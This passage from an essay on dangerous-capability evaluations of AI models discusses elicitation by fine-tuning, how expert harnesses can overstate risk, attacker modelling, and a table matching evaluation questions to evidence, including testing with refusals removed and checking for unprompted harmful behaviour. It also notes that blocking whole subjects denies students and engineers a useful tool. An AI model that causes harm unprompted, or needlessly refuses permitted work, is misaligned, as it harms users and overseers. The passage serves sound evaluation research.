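If the danger is that the model will do something harmful by itself, evaluators have no attacker to imitate, so they need to show that nothing in ordinary use would bring out more ability than their tests did. Training the model on tasks like the dangerous one is often the best way to check, because a little training should reveal a skill the model already has.

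This can still fail for ordinary reasons. The training tasks may be too few or too different from the dangerous one. Graders may not be able to tell excellent answers from mediocre ones. Human examples can also teach a model a worse method than its own. In RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might give up a strategy that suited it.

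These problems all cause evaluators to underestimate the model, but heavy elicitation can make a model look more dangerous than it is when most people use it. A team that spends months on a harness, generates 100 answers to each question and has experts fix every obvious mistake is measuring the experts' skill as well as the model's. Someone without that expertise might get nothing useful from the same model. If the developer then blocks whole subjects, biology students and security engineers lose a useful tool because of an ability that hardly anyone could have used.

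Typical users may never discover a model's unused abilities, but a safety evaluation usually has to consider the most capable attacker. If only one user in 100,000 would discover how to get dangerous help from a model, about ten in a million would, and any of them could publish the method. However, an evaluation can overstate the risk when the evaluators contribute something that attackers lack. A red team of virologists, for example, may succeed because its members already know how to complete the task. Evaluators can correct for this by choosing testers who resemble the likely attackers and comparing their results with those of similar people who don't have the model.

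Unprompted tool use also reduces the difference between what expert and ordinary users can get from a model. Model C's interpreter helps only people who know to ask for Python, but it would help everyone if the model used it unprompted. As models get better at this, developers have less reason to expect that a dangerous ability will be available only to people who know how to ask for it.

### Matching the score to the question

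A single score can't serve all these purposes, so an evaluator should decide what the result is for before deciding how much help to give the model.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Could a skilled attacker use the model to cause harm? | The best score with expert prompts and good tools, and with refusals removed |
| Could the model cause harm if someone stole its weights? | The best score after further training, plus a margin for later methods |
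| What would an ordinary user get from it? | The score with the usual tools and typical requests |
| Would the model cause harm without being asked? | Its unprompted behaviour over many realistic tasks |

A low best-elicited score also helps answer the last question. A model that can't break into a network with expert help is very unlikely to do so unaided. If the score is high, evaluators have to look at what the model does when nobody suggests the harmful action. A low rate of unprompted harm is good news, but less dependable than a lack of ability, because a new harness or a different kind of task may change the model's behaviour.

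When a test instructs a model to take a safety precaution, a high score can be misleading. If a hospital's model checks drug doses with a calculator only when a nurse tells it to, a test that includes the instruction doesn't measure how the model handles doses that nobody asks it to check.
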